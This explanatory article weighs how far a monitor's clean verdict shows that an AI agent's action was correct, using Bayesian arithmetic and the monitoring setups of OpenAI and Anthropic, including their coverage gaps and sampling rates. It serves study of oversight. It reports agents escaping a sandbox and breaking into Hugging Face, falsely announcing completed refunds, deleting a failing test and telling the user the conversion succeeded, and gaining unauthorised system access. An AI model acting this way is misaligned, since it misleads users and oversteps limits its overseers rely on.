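# How far automated monitoring of AI agents' actions can count as evidence that those actions are correct

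## Agents, monitors and what it means for an action to be correct

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that acts through tools: it edits files, runs code, sends payments. The surrounding software logs the agent's messages, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. This log is the agent's record, which many papers call a trace or a transcript. People cannot read all the records that agents produce, so companies that run agents have a second AI system, a monitor, read them and flag whatever looks wrong. A clean verdict means that the monitor reviewed an action and reported nothing wrong. How good clean verdicts are as evidence that the agent did its work correctly depends on what the monitor read, how often it misses errors, and what "correctly" means.

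In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated afterwards. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, which were often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents that developers use inside their own companies, according to monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*.

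Suppose a passenger asks an airline's AI customer-service agent for a refund. The agent looks up the booking, makes some calls to the airline's systems, and tells the passenger that $686 is being refunded to their card. A monitor reads the exchange and flags nothing. What does the airline now know about whether the agent acted correctly?

A monitor's approval of a refund does not establish that the refund exists. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) opens with a similar case, in which an agent announces a refund but the database has no record of one. Advani calls this false success and looked for it in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of these the agent's last message claimed that the job was done. The language models that Advani used to judge the runs tended to treat a confident closing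 message as a sign of completion, so it would not be surprising if a monitor approved a run in which the refund was missing.

Even if the refund is in the database, the agent may have skipped an identity check that the airline requires, or it may have exactly followed an airline refund rule that is itself mistaken.

### Three senses of "correct"

These possibilities correspond to three different things that people mean when they call an action correct.

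An action is correct in its result if it achieved what the user asked for, such as refunding the right amount, for the right booking, to the right card. It is correct in its conduct if every step stayed within what the agent was allowed to do. Both judgments depend on a specification, which states what the action was supposed to achieve and what the agent was allowed to do, and which can itself be wrong.

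An agent can follow the rules and still produce a wrong result, or break them and produce a right one. An agent that misreads a booking number, for example, may refund the wrong passenger while using only a tool it was allowed to use and telling no lies. For the opposite case, Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues on "corrupt success", in which the final state is right but the agent bypassed a policy check or made up a communication along the way. Cao and colleagues found such violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that an earlier version of the benchmark had scored as successes. Even the low end of that range would make a good result weak evidence of good conduct, though the figures are subject to errors by the language-model judges used for part of the scoring.

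Errors in the specification are harder to detect. If an airline means to refund the difference between two fares but writes "full fare" into its policy, an agent that refunds the full fare and follows every step will pass any check of its result or conduct against the written policy. Benchmarks have the same problem. tau2-bench gives a run full marks when the final state of the database matches the task specification, so a mistake in the specification becomes a mistake in the score. Finding such a mistake takes evidence from outside the specification, usually from a person who knows what they wanted. OpenAI's alignment blog describes one way to collect such evidence, in which a reasoning model reads real conversations and infers from the users' reactions that something went wrong, sometimes when the users have not noticed it themselves. Such a method is aimed at results, but it might occasionally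 expose a bad specification too, since a passenger can be unhappy with a refund that the agent processed exactly as instructed. It needs the affected person to be in the conversation, so it would not pick up a reaction from the airline, which loses money on every full-fare refund but takes no part in the conversation.

Most of the monitors that AI companies describe publicly are built to detect misconduct. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, companies worry that a misaligned model (one whose behaviour departs from what its developers intend) could use its access to sabotage their work, so they have monitors flag "suspicious activity" for human reviewers. Tarre (2026) reported in March, in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, that OpenAI's earlier system for its coding agents looked for behaviour at odds with the user's intent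 or with the company's security and compliance rules. A botched result could count as at odds with the user's intent, but a single reviewer given those instructions will mostly look for rule-breaking. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring, along with fixed test suites and adversarial audits, as a way to measure alignment, which is different from accuracy.

So when a misconduct monitor flags nothing, that is evidence mainly about the agent's conduct. In the refund case, this makes it less likely that the agent got around a control or covered something up, but it is rather weak evidence that the passenger has the money. The two questions overlap somewhat, because the monitor might catch an agent that hits an error and hides it, but an honest mistake involves no misconduct for it to detect.

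Some people also want monitors to detect plain mistakes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls a system monitorable to the degree that people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists plain mistakes among the things to detect, along with unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, also covers failures to meet the user's goals. Zhang (2026), of the research group Transluce, gives a working example in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which searched 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for problems including overstated success. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, noted the removal in its reasoning, and then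 told the user that the tests were converted. Zhang found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of sessions.

### Kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor is a fixed rule, such as one that flags any refund above $500 or any command that deletes a directory. Rules take very little compute, and people can predict where they will fail, because a rule fires on exactly what its author wrote down. They can work well on narrow questions. Advani used two sets of text patterns to sort failed runs into those where the agent claimed success ("has been processed", "all set") and those where it admitted failure ("I'm unable to"). On a sample of 200, the patterns matched human readers' labels 91.5% of the time, compared with 83.5% for GPT-5 using the same definitions. But the patterns only sorted runs that Advani already knew had failed, and no pattern in the closing message could have established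 that the refund was missing.

A different kind of monitor uses the agent's internal states. A language model computes large arrays of numbers, called activations, as it produces text, and engineers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in them. This takes little extra computation, since the model computes the activations anyway, but it requires access to the model's internals. What a probe detects depends on its training examples. OpenAI trains probes to detect signs of misconduct. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) instead used an agent's internal states to detect silent failures, in which the agent stopped early, raised no error and answered fluently. On the paper's agent benchmark, this worked better than using the transcript's length or the similarity of its text.

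Another kind of monitor is a language-model reviewer, which receives the record with written instructions about what to flag. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice now, alongside traditional security and network monitoring. The reviewer may read the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning text written before the model acts), or both, and its output is an opinion about that text. It can handle situations that no rule-writer foresaw. The reviewer can also be less capable than the agent. Anthropic reviews the transcripts of its internal agents after the fact with models weaker than the ones being monitored, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026).

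An investigating agent can also use its own tools to search older records, run code and query logs. When it queries the payment database to see whether the $686 refund is there, it moves from judging the record to direct verification, which means checking an action against the resulting state, an executed test or a proof, without relying on anyone's reading of the record. Direct checks have gaps too, since a test covers only what somebody thought to test. But the strength of the evidence depends more on whether the monitor reads about a refund or looks for it in the database than on what kind of monitor does the reading.

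Monitors also differ in when they run. Partnership on AI argues for real-time detection, which watches the agent as it works and can halt it or call in a person, while GovAI studies offline monitoring, which reads transcripts later. Partnership on AI counts financial transactions among the irreversible actions, which a late flag cannot prevent. But a verdict reached the next morning can be just as good evidence of whether the refund was correct as one reached at the moment of payment.

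### OpenAI's layered system

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a system that runs several of these kinds of monitor in sequence, starting with those that need the fewest resources. NDTV Profit's news report *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* and Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI* (2026) give the details.

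Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which OpenAI tunes to catch as many cases as possible, accepting false alarms. Everything the probes flag goes to Layer 1. OpenAI also sends Layer 1 a random 5% of what the probes don't flag, because it is still assessing whether they detect unfamiliar forms of misalignment. Frontier reinforcement learning, the training in which OpenAI's most advanced models learn from rewards, skips the probes and starts at Layer 1, as does internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

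At Layer 1, a language-model reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. For the two streams that start at this layer, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up space in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart.

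When the reviewer raises a flag, Layer 2, an investigating agent, examines the case. The reviewer saw only the recent part of the history, but the investigator can read all of it. It can also find out what a given evaluation was for, and write and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI's security investigator looks for incidents that may need someone to step in, such as an agent that has escaped its sandbox. A separate alignment investigator looks for behaviour that deserves study even if it poses no immediate danger.

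Layer 3 exists only for sensitive workloads: internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning. At this layer, the system compares the transcript with outside evidence, including network logs, other system telemetry and information from past incidents. The security investigator decides whether to alert a person. In workloads without Layer 3, the security investigator at Layer 2 can alert a person itself.

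High-priority alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the workload automatically. Diario TI reports that false alarms make round-the-clock paging impractical for most traffic, so only alerts from frontier training can page staff at night. Alerts from other workloads page staff during working hours, except for internal Codex traffic, where OpenAI has turned off paging. A version of the system also monitors some customers' use of the most capable models, but it does not routinely pass cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. It can pause the conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

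As the two outlets describe them, none of the four layers is meant to check whether the agent's work is correct. The strength of the evidence also varies within the system. For traffic that starts at Layer 0, "nothing flagged" usually means that the probes flagged nothing and no language model read the record, since 95% of what the probes pass goes no further. For internal Codex traffic, it means at least that a reviewer read the recent conversation. If an investigator has reconstructed the events behind a flag and dismissed it, that is a much stronger clean verdict than either.

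Each filter in a stack also misses some errors. Suppose Layers 1, 2 and 3 each pass on 90% of the real incidents that reach them. Then about 73% of real incidents (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) lead to an alert. The later layers are meant to spare people false alarms, and they can only lower the share of real incidents that lead to an alert. Diario TI notes that OpenAI has tested the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, but that its post gives no numerical detection rates.

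### The quantities, and a running example

To reason about clean verdicts in general one needs a few numbers, and some care with their names.

Coverage is the share of an agent's actions that a monitor reviews. monika_j and Hobbhahn are right to list it as a separate claim from the monitor's ability to detect, because even an excellent monitor provides no evidence about an action it never reviewed.

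Recall is the share of wrong actions that the monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share that it does not flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct actions that the monitor flags. Many papers use the terms "false negative" and "false positive" instead, and their meaning depends on what counts as a positive. If a positive is a wrong action, a false negative is a miss and a false positive is a false alarm. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) counts a successful run as a positive, so its false negatives are successes that the judge rejected and its false positives are failures that the judge accepted.

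The base rate is the share of all actions that are wrong before any monitoring. It depends on the agent and its tasks, not on the monitor. Of Advani's customer-service runs, 17.5% failed, with rates of about 11% in telecom and 22% in retail. The rate per action may be far lower, because a failed run can contain dozens of actions of which only one was wrong.

All of these except coverage depend on ground truth, the best available knowledge of whether an action was in fact correct. In tau2-bench it comes from the final state of the database. Elsewhere it comes from human labels, and the way people write them can make a monitor look more accurate than it is. Naagarajan and Streif looked at tests in which a monitor must name the step where a run went irretrievably wrong. A rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, because the labels usually pointed there. The same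 rule's accuracy fell to near chance on failures where replaying the run could confirm the decisive step.

In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 10,000 actions, and 500 of them are wrong, a base rate of 5%. A monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate reviews all 10,000 actions, so coverage is complete.

| | Monitor flags it | Clean verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 400 | 100 | 500 |
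| Correct actions | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

The monitor flags 400 of the 500 wrong actions (80%) and misses 100. It also flags 475 of the 9,500 correct actions (5%). The company that runs the agent sees only the totals in the bottom row, 875 flags and 9,125 clean verdicts. To fill in the two rows above, the company would need to know whether each action was actually correct, and if it knew that, it would not need the monitor.

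## What a clean verdict is worth as evidence

The company in the example can use estimates of the base rate, the recall and the false-alarm rate to work out how many of its 9,125 clean verdicts are probably mistaken, but not which ones.

### How far one verdict moves the odds

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The rule is simplest to apply to odds, which here are the chance that an action is wrong divided by the chance that it is correct. A base rate of 5% gives odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the ratio of the evidence's probability if the action were wrong to its probability if the action were correct.

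The evidence here is a clean verdict, which a wrong action gets at the miss rate and a correct action gets at 1 minus the false-alarm rate. This gives

odds after a clean verdict = odds before × miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)

With 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, the ratio is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. Multiplying odds of 1 to 19 by 0.21 gives odds of about 0.011, or a probability of about 1.1%. The table of 10,000 actions gives the same answer, since 100 of the 9,125 unflagged actions are wrong. A clean verdict from this monitor therefore cuts the chance of error from 5% to about 1.1%.

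Doctors use the same ratio to interpret a negative test. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* defines the "negative likelihood ratio" as (1 − sensitivity)/specificity, where sensitivity is the medical name for recall and specificity is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. A ratio of 0 rules the disease out, and a ratio of 1 means the test has no diagnostic value. *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics*, a German-language article, gives a rough scale on which a ratio below 0.1 makes the disease very unlikely and one between 0.2 and 0.5 excludes it only moderately. The example monitor's ratio of 0.21 is in the moderate band. The monitor would need a recall of about 90.5% to reach 0.1.

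High recall does not guarantee a good ratio. A monitor that flagged 80% of all actions at random would have 80% recall, but its false-alarm rate would also be 80%, so the ratio would be 0.2/0.2 = 1. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) consider a language-model judge that marks every answer correct, and so reports 100% accuracy however bad the answers are. Its ratio is also 1, so its approval is no evidence that an answer is correct.

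### The same verdict at different base rates

Labels like "very unlikely" can mislead, because the ratio multiplies the starting odds and the result depends on both. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence models for imaging detection of hepatic steatosis* pools studies of AI systems that look for fatty liver disease in scans. In it, a negative result with a ratio of 0.09 lowers a patient's chance of disease from 25% to 3%. The same result would lower a 5% chance to below 0.5%.

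The next table applies the example monitor (80% recall, 5% false alarms) to 10,000 actions by agents with different base rates.

| Base rate | Wrong actions | Clean verdicts | Wrong actions among them | Chance of error after a clean verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | about 9,493 | 2 | 0.02% (1 in 4,700) |
| 5% | 500 | 9,125 | 100 | 1.1% (1 in 91) |
| 30% | 3,000 | 7,250 | 600 | 8.3% (1 in 12) |

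In the top row, most of the assurance comes from the agent, which is right 999 times in 1,000 before any monitoring. The monitor makes errors about five times rarer among the actions it passes. It is equally effective in the bottom row, but one in twelve of the actions it passes there is still wrong. A company that doesn't know its agent's base rate of errors can't tell which row it is in, even if it knows everything about its monitor.

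Using one likelihood ratio in all three rows assumes that the monitor is equally good at each base rate. *Questioning the "SPIN and SNOUT" rule in clinical testing* treats likelihood ratios as independent of how common the disease is. This assumption is less safe for agents, because a high base rate may mean that the tasks are hard, and errors on hard tasks could well be harder for the monitor to spot. In that case, the true figure for the bottom row is worse than 8.3%.

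The formula applies to whole runs as well as to single actions, as long as all the numbers refer to the same unit. 17.5% of runs failed in Advani's customer-service benchmark. If a monitor judged each of those runs once, with the same recall and false-alarm rate as in the example, about 4.3% of the runs it passed would be failures.

### How good a monitor would have to be

The formula can also be used to find the recall needed for a target error rate. Suppose the company wants at most one wrong action in 10,000 unflagged ones, which means odds of 1 to 9,999 after the verdict. Starting from odds of 1 to 19, it needs a ratio of about 0.0019. With a 5% false-alarm rate, this requires a miss rate of about 0.18%, or a recall of about 99.8%. In the example, the monitor could miss only about one of the 500 wrong actions, compared with the 100 it misses now.

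Reducing false alarms would hardly make a clean verdict stronger evidence. Even if the monitor raised none, its ratio would only fall from 0.21 to 0.20. When the false-alarm rate is already this low, the value of a clean verdict depends almost entirely on recall, though fewer false alarms would still save people time.

Improving the agent greatly lowers the recall the monitor needs. At a base rate of 30%, the monitor would need a recall of about 99.98% to meet the same target of one in 10,000, while at a base rate of 0.1%, 90.5% is enough.

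### Errors add up over a task

An agent usually takes many steps to complete a task, and the user normally cares about all of them. If each of 20 steps still has a 1.1% chance of being wrong after a clean verdict, and the errors are independent, then the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.989^20, or about 80%. About 20% of such tasks therefore contain a wrong step, even though the monitor approved every step. Without monitoring, 64% would contain one, so the monitor helps a great deal. But at 100 steps, the chance of at least one wrong step rises to 67% even with monitoring.

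Errors in real tasks are probably not independent. An agent that misreads a booking number at step 2 may look up the wrong fare at step 5 and refund the wrong passenger at step 9. When errors cluster like this, fewer tasks contain one. If wrong steps always came together, the share of tasks with an error could be as low as 1.1%. It can't be higher than 22%, the sum of the 20 separate chances, so the independent case is close to the worst one. The agent may also notice a wrong step and undo it, so an error doesn't always spoil the task.

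False alarms matter more for a whole task than for a single verdict. The example monitor gives each step a clean verdict about 91% of the time, so if the verdicts are independent, only about 16% of 20-step tasks receive no flags. Even when every step is correct, only 36% of these tasks receive no flags. A company that trusted only tasks without flags would have to send most of its tasks to people.

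To keep the chance of a wrong step in a 20-step task below 1%, each step can have only about a 0.05% chance of being wrong after a clean verdict. If 5% of steps are wrong to begin with, the monitor must catch about 99.1% of them.

### One action, or a rate

Clean verdicts bear on claims about a single action, such as "This refund is correct", and on claims about an error rate, such as "This agent gets fewer than one refund in 1,000 wrong". They bear on the two in different ways, and evidence that is good enough for one can be poor for the other.

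The 1.1% figure is an average over all the actions the monitor passed, so it may not apply to the passenger's $686 refund. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 actions are refunds, of which 23% are wrong, and the other 9,000 are simple lookups, of which 3% are wrong. The overall base rate is still 5%. With the same monitor, a refund that gets a clean verdict has a 5.9% chance of being wrong, while a lookup that gets one has about a 0.65% chance. An estimate for this refund should start from the base rate for similar refunds, though people will sometimes disagree about which refunds are similar.

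For a claim about a rate, no one needs to know which actions are wrong. It is tempting to take the share of clean verdicts as the agent's accuracy, but in the example this would give 91.25% when the true figure is 95%. Lee and colleagues correct such figures with a formula that goes back to Rogan and Gladen's work on disease screening in 1978:

accuracy = (share of clean verdicts + recall − 1) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

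For the example, this is (0.9125 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.95. With this monitor, the uncorrected share understates the accuracy of agents that are right more than 80% of the time, because false alarms outnumber misses. Below 80%, it overstates accuracy. When 70% of actions are correct, for instance, 72.5% get a clean verdict.

### When people check every flag and find no error

Suppose that the company monitors *n* actions, people check every flag, and they confirm no errors. This is the best result that monitoring can produce. It puts an upper limit on the error rate but does not show that the rate is zero.

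If the true error rate is *p*, each action has a chance of *p* × recall of being both wrong and flagged. The chance that *n* independent actions produce no confirmed error is then (1 − *p* × recall) multiplied by itself *n* times. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

error rate ≤ about 3 / (*n* × recall)

With perfect recall, this is the statistical rule of three. For 10,000 actions and 80% recall, the bound is 3/8,000, or about 0.04%. At that rate, the next 10,000 actions would contain about four wrong ones.

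Vets face the same problem when they try to show that a country's cattle are free of an infection. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, give the chance of finding at least one case as 1 − (1 − *p* × sensitivity)^*n*, where *p* is a low prevalence chosen in advance. The formula does not include false alarms because vets investigate each positive result until they confirm or dismiss it. The same holds for flags on an agent's actions only if people check them properly. If a tired reviewer dismisses a flag on a real error, that error counts as a miss, so the sensitivity in the formula has to be the recall of the monitor and the reviewers together.

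The protocol for a study of coronavirus in England, *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus*, illustrates the size of the adjustment. It assumed a test with 65% sensitivity. At that sensitivity, 476 tests in a local area with no positives would exclude a prevalence above 1.2%. The simple formula gives about 1.0%.

One confirmed error does not show that the error rate is above the bound. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross-border pathogens* notes that if every test in a disease survey is negative, one can conclude that prevalence is below the chosen threshold, but a positive test does not establish that it is above. For the agent, one confirmed error in 10,000 actions raises the upper bound from about 0.04% to about 0.06%.

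If nobody checks the flags, the bound is much looser. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, a paper on a tapeworm infection, gives a method that works from the raw number of positives. For the agent with the 0.1% base rate, 10,000 actions produce about 508 flags, nearly all of them false alarms. From that count, the method can only show with 95% confidence that the agent's error rate is below about 0.6%, six times the true figure. The method also requires the company to know the false-alarm rate very accurately, because an error of one percentage point in that rate would be ten times the 0.1% being measured.

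The bound weakens when many actions come from the same task. Such actions are partly repeats of the same observation, since an agent that has understood the task will tend to get all of them right. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) describes a standard correction for animals from the same herd, the design effect, which is 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ, where *b* is the number of observations per group and ρ measures how alike observations in a group are, from 0 to 1. If the 10,000 actions come from 500 tasks of 20 actions each, and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 4.8. The company then has the equivalent of about 2,080 independent actions, and its bound rises from 0.04% to 0.18%.

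The bound depends on the monitor's recall. At 10% recall, 10,000 actions without a confirmed error give a bound of 0.3%, and at 1% recall they give 3%. As recall approaches zero, the bound passes 100% and excludes nothing. So a company that does not know its monitor's recall has no bound, however many actions it has monitored. For a single action, it could use its best guess at the recall and get a rough answer. Over 10,000 actions, the error in that guess does not average out, because if the recall is lower than the company thinks, it is lower for all of them.

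A monitor that had stopped working would also produce a long run of clean verdicts. With a 5% false-alarm rate, 10,000 actions should produce around 500 flags even if the agent never makes a mistake. If there are none, the monitor is most likely broken. A normal number of false alarms shows that the monitor is running, but not that it can recognise an error.

### What failure-free operation can show

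Engineers debated this question about ordinary software decades ago. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how much one can learn by running a program and seeing no failures. Their main example was the requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation.

If an observer starts with no view about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for *t₀* hours without failing, the chance, for that observer, that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is *t₀*/(*t* + *t₀*). So after 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion more hours without a failure has to watch a billion failure-free hours first.

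Their calculation assumes that somebody notices a failure when it happens. If failures are noticed only through a monitor, a quiet hour is one in which the monitor flagged no real error, though it may have missed some. Under the same assumptions, *t₀* must then be multiplied by the monitor's recall, so 1,000 quiet hours count as 800 if the recall is 80%, and as 100 if it is 10%.

Anyone who claims much more than this is relying on what they believed beforehand. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants to claim an even chance of a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe that claim before the test begins. Such a belief can be reasonable, but it needs its own evidence.

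The record must also come from conditions like those the agent now runs in. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a reliability figure from one environment cannot be applied to another, and that a repair can introduce a new fault. Replacing an agent's underlying model or giving it a new tool is at least as drastic a change as a repair. The clean verdicts from before such a change are still some evidence, but the company would need some reason to think that the new agent is no worse than the old one.

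In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that fast computers now make very long tests feasible. This leaves other doubts, such as whether the test oracle, which decides if each output was right, is completely trustworthy. They also explain that the limit on what anyone can claim depends on the system and the available evidence, and reject the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit.

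A monitor is this kind of oracle, and agents produce huge numbers of actions to test it on. With a million monitored actions, no confirmed errors and 80% recall, the bound is about four errors per million actions. If recall is 8%, the bound is about 38 per million. Another million actions with no confirmed errors would halve either bound but wouldn't show which one is right.

### Running the same monitor twice

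Running the monitor again on actions it passed adds less evidence than an independent check would, because the second run reads the same record with the same instructions and abilities, so it will tend to miss the same errors. If the two runs were independent, the company could multiply the odds of error by 0.21 twice, and the chance of error would fall from 5% to about 0.23%.

Suppose that 400 of the 500 wrong actions are easy errors, which the monitor catches 98% of the time, and 100 are hard ones, which it catches 8% of the time. The overall recall is 80%, as before. The first run misses 8 easy errors and 92 hard ones. The second run catches nearly all of the 8 but only about 7 of the 92, so it finds about 15 of the 100 errors that the first run missed. An independent run would have found 80. If the second run raises no new false alarms, the chance of error is about 0.9% after two clean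 verdicts, compared with 1.1% after one.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why the same thing happens when separate teams write separate versions of a program. If one version fails on some input, that suggests the input is difficult, which makes the other version more likely to fail on it too. In the experiments they cite, using separate versions improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Two runs of one monitor have even more in common than two programs by different teams. A different monitor would add more evidence than a second run if it misses different errors.

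Reruns reduce the random variation in a language model's answers, so it matters what an error bar covers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) includes a checklist for reporting the results of language-model judges, with an item on whether a confidence interval reflects repeated runs of the judge, the sampling of the test cases, the sampling of the human-labelled examples, or some mix of these. If a monitor misses the same error every time, an interval based only on repeated runs can be very narrow around a wrong answer.

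### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

A clean verdict lowers the odds of error whenever the monitor flags wrong actions more often than correct ones, or equivalently, whenever its miss rate is smaller than 1 minus its false-alarm rate. Any monitor that does better than chance meets this condition, so its clean verdicts are evidence that the actions were correct. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", often used against arguments from silence, is therefore false for most monitors if taken literally. Meletis and colleagues describe their whole field as "quantifying the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence".

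Unless a monitor never misses an error, no number of clean verdicts can prove that an action is correct, because some chance of error remains. A clean verdict from a weak monitor is almost no evidence at all. If a monitor catches 2% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct actions, a clean verdict lowers a 5% chance of error to 4.95%, which is too small a change to act on.

In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer disputes the common rule that absence of evidence counts only when one would strongly expect to find evidence. Geologists and others who study the distant past argue from absence even when a find would be unlikely, and Brewer defends this practice as a way to start investigating related hypotheses. The objection works against an all-or-nothing rule but not against Bayes' rule, which doesn't require a strong expectation. A monitor with 20% recall and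 a 5% false-alarm rate will probably miss any given error, but its clean verdict still lowers a 5% chance of error to 4.2%. Brewer's proposal fits monitoring quite well, because a surprisingly clean record is a good reason to investigate whether the monitor would have flagged an error.

The slogan is exactly right when recall equals the false-alarm rate, as with the monitor that flags at random, and when no monitor read the action. The ratio is 1 in both cases.

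## How much of what agents do is monitored

If no monitor read an action, the absence of a flag does not change the chance that the action is wrong. In the running example, that chance is 5%, compared with 1.1% for an action that the monitor reviewed and passed. The two actions look the same on a dashboard that shows only flags, because neither was flagged.

Suppose the monitor reviews only 85% of the 10,000 actions. If errors are equally common among the actions it doesn't review, it reviews 425 of the 500 wrong actions, flags 340 and passes 85. The other 75 wrong actions are among the 1,500 it doesn't review. About 9,256 actions are unflagged, and 160 of them (1.7%) are wrong.

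Unmonitored actions may well have a higher error rate than monitored ones, since unusual tools and experimental setups are harder to connect to a monitor and probably also produce more errors. If half of the errors fall in the unmonitored 15%, the error rate among unflagged actions rises to 3.2%.

| | Wrong and flagged | Wrong, with a clean verdict | Wrong and never reviewed | Error rate among unflagged actions |
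|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full coverage | 400 | 100 | 0 | 1.1% |
| 85% coverage, errors spread evenly | 340 | 85 | 75 | 1.7% |
| 85% coverage, half the errors unseen | 200 | 50 | 250 | 3.2% |

In the bottom row, the company sees about 613 flags, compared with about 744 in the row above and 875 with full coverage. Someone watching the flag count would think the agent had improved.

### OpenAI's figures

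In March 2026, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding-agent traffic, mostly from custom or local setups, was outside its monitoring. A much lower estimate of coverage came out on 22 October. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, had examined the monitoring system from inside the company. They estimated that about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was "eligible" for monitoring, according to the news outlet CNA. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that the researchers assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, and that OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the published summary.

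Both figures can be right. The March figure is about coding agents, while the October figure is about all internal agents that run on the stronger models. For example, if coding agents produced 85% of that traffic, and OpenAI monitored nearly all of their work and nothing else, it could truthfully have reported 99.9% while outsiders found 85%. The figures also describe different months. And "eligible" presumably means that the system was set up to review the traffic, which does not guarantee that it did.

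Another outside finding is harder to reconcile with the March claim. Diario TI reports that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, so this traffic is close to what the March figure described. The gap may have opened after March, or OpenAI may have counted some traffic as monitored when it was only meant to be. If the same 10% loss applied to all eligible traffic, monitors would have reviewed roughly 68% to 85% of what agents on the stronger models did, which would put the 85% in the running example at the optimistic end.

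OpenAI has since expanded the system. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), it said its monitoring now covers most of the settings in which it deploys frontier models, inside and outside the company, and every internal deployment in which a model has tools. The outside estimate is too old to confirm or refute this. The claim is also about deployments rather than actions, and traffic that starts with OpenAI's activation probes can count as "monitored" even if no language model read the record.

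### Anthropic's sampling

Anthropic has published sampling rates for different kinds of internal traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, lists them. "Extended thinking" in the table is Anthropic's name for chain of thought.

| Internal traffic | Share that a monitor reviews |
|---|---|
| Outputs with extended thinking, from common agent software | All |
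| High-impact tool calls from common coding-agent software | 25% |
| Outputs with extended thinking and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Calculating overall coverage from these rates requires knowing how much traffic is in each row. Anthropic says that most of its high-risk internal use happens where monitors are running, but Diario TI notes that the company gives no percentages. The rows also differ in whether the monitor reads the prompt as well as what the model wrote, which it does for all traffic except the outputs with extended thinking.

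The incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, where models gained unauthorised access to real systems, all happened in traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%, or one item in 500. If the monitor caught 80% of the wrong actions it checked, it would flag a given wrong action in that traffic about one time in 625. The same kind of error would have to happen about 430 times before there was an even chance of at least one flag. If an action had a 5% chance of being wrong, the absence of a flag would lower that chance only to 4.99%.

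A small sample can still support a claim about an agent's error rate. If an agent takes ten million actions, a random 0.2% of them is 20,000. If people check every flag in that sample and confirm no errors, the agent's error rate is probably below 0.02%. That would be a strong result for most purposes, but the agent could still have taken almost 1,900 wrong actions among the ten million. If one of them was an attack on somebody else's servers, the sample would most likely not include it.

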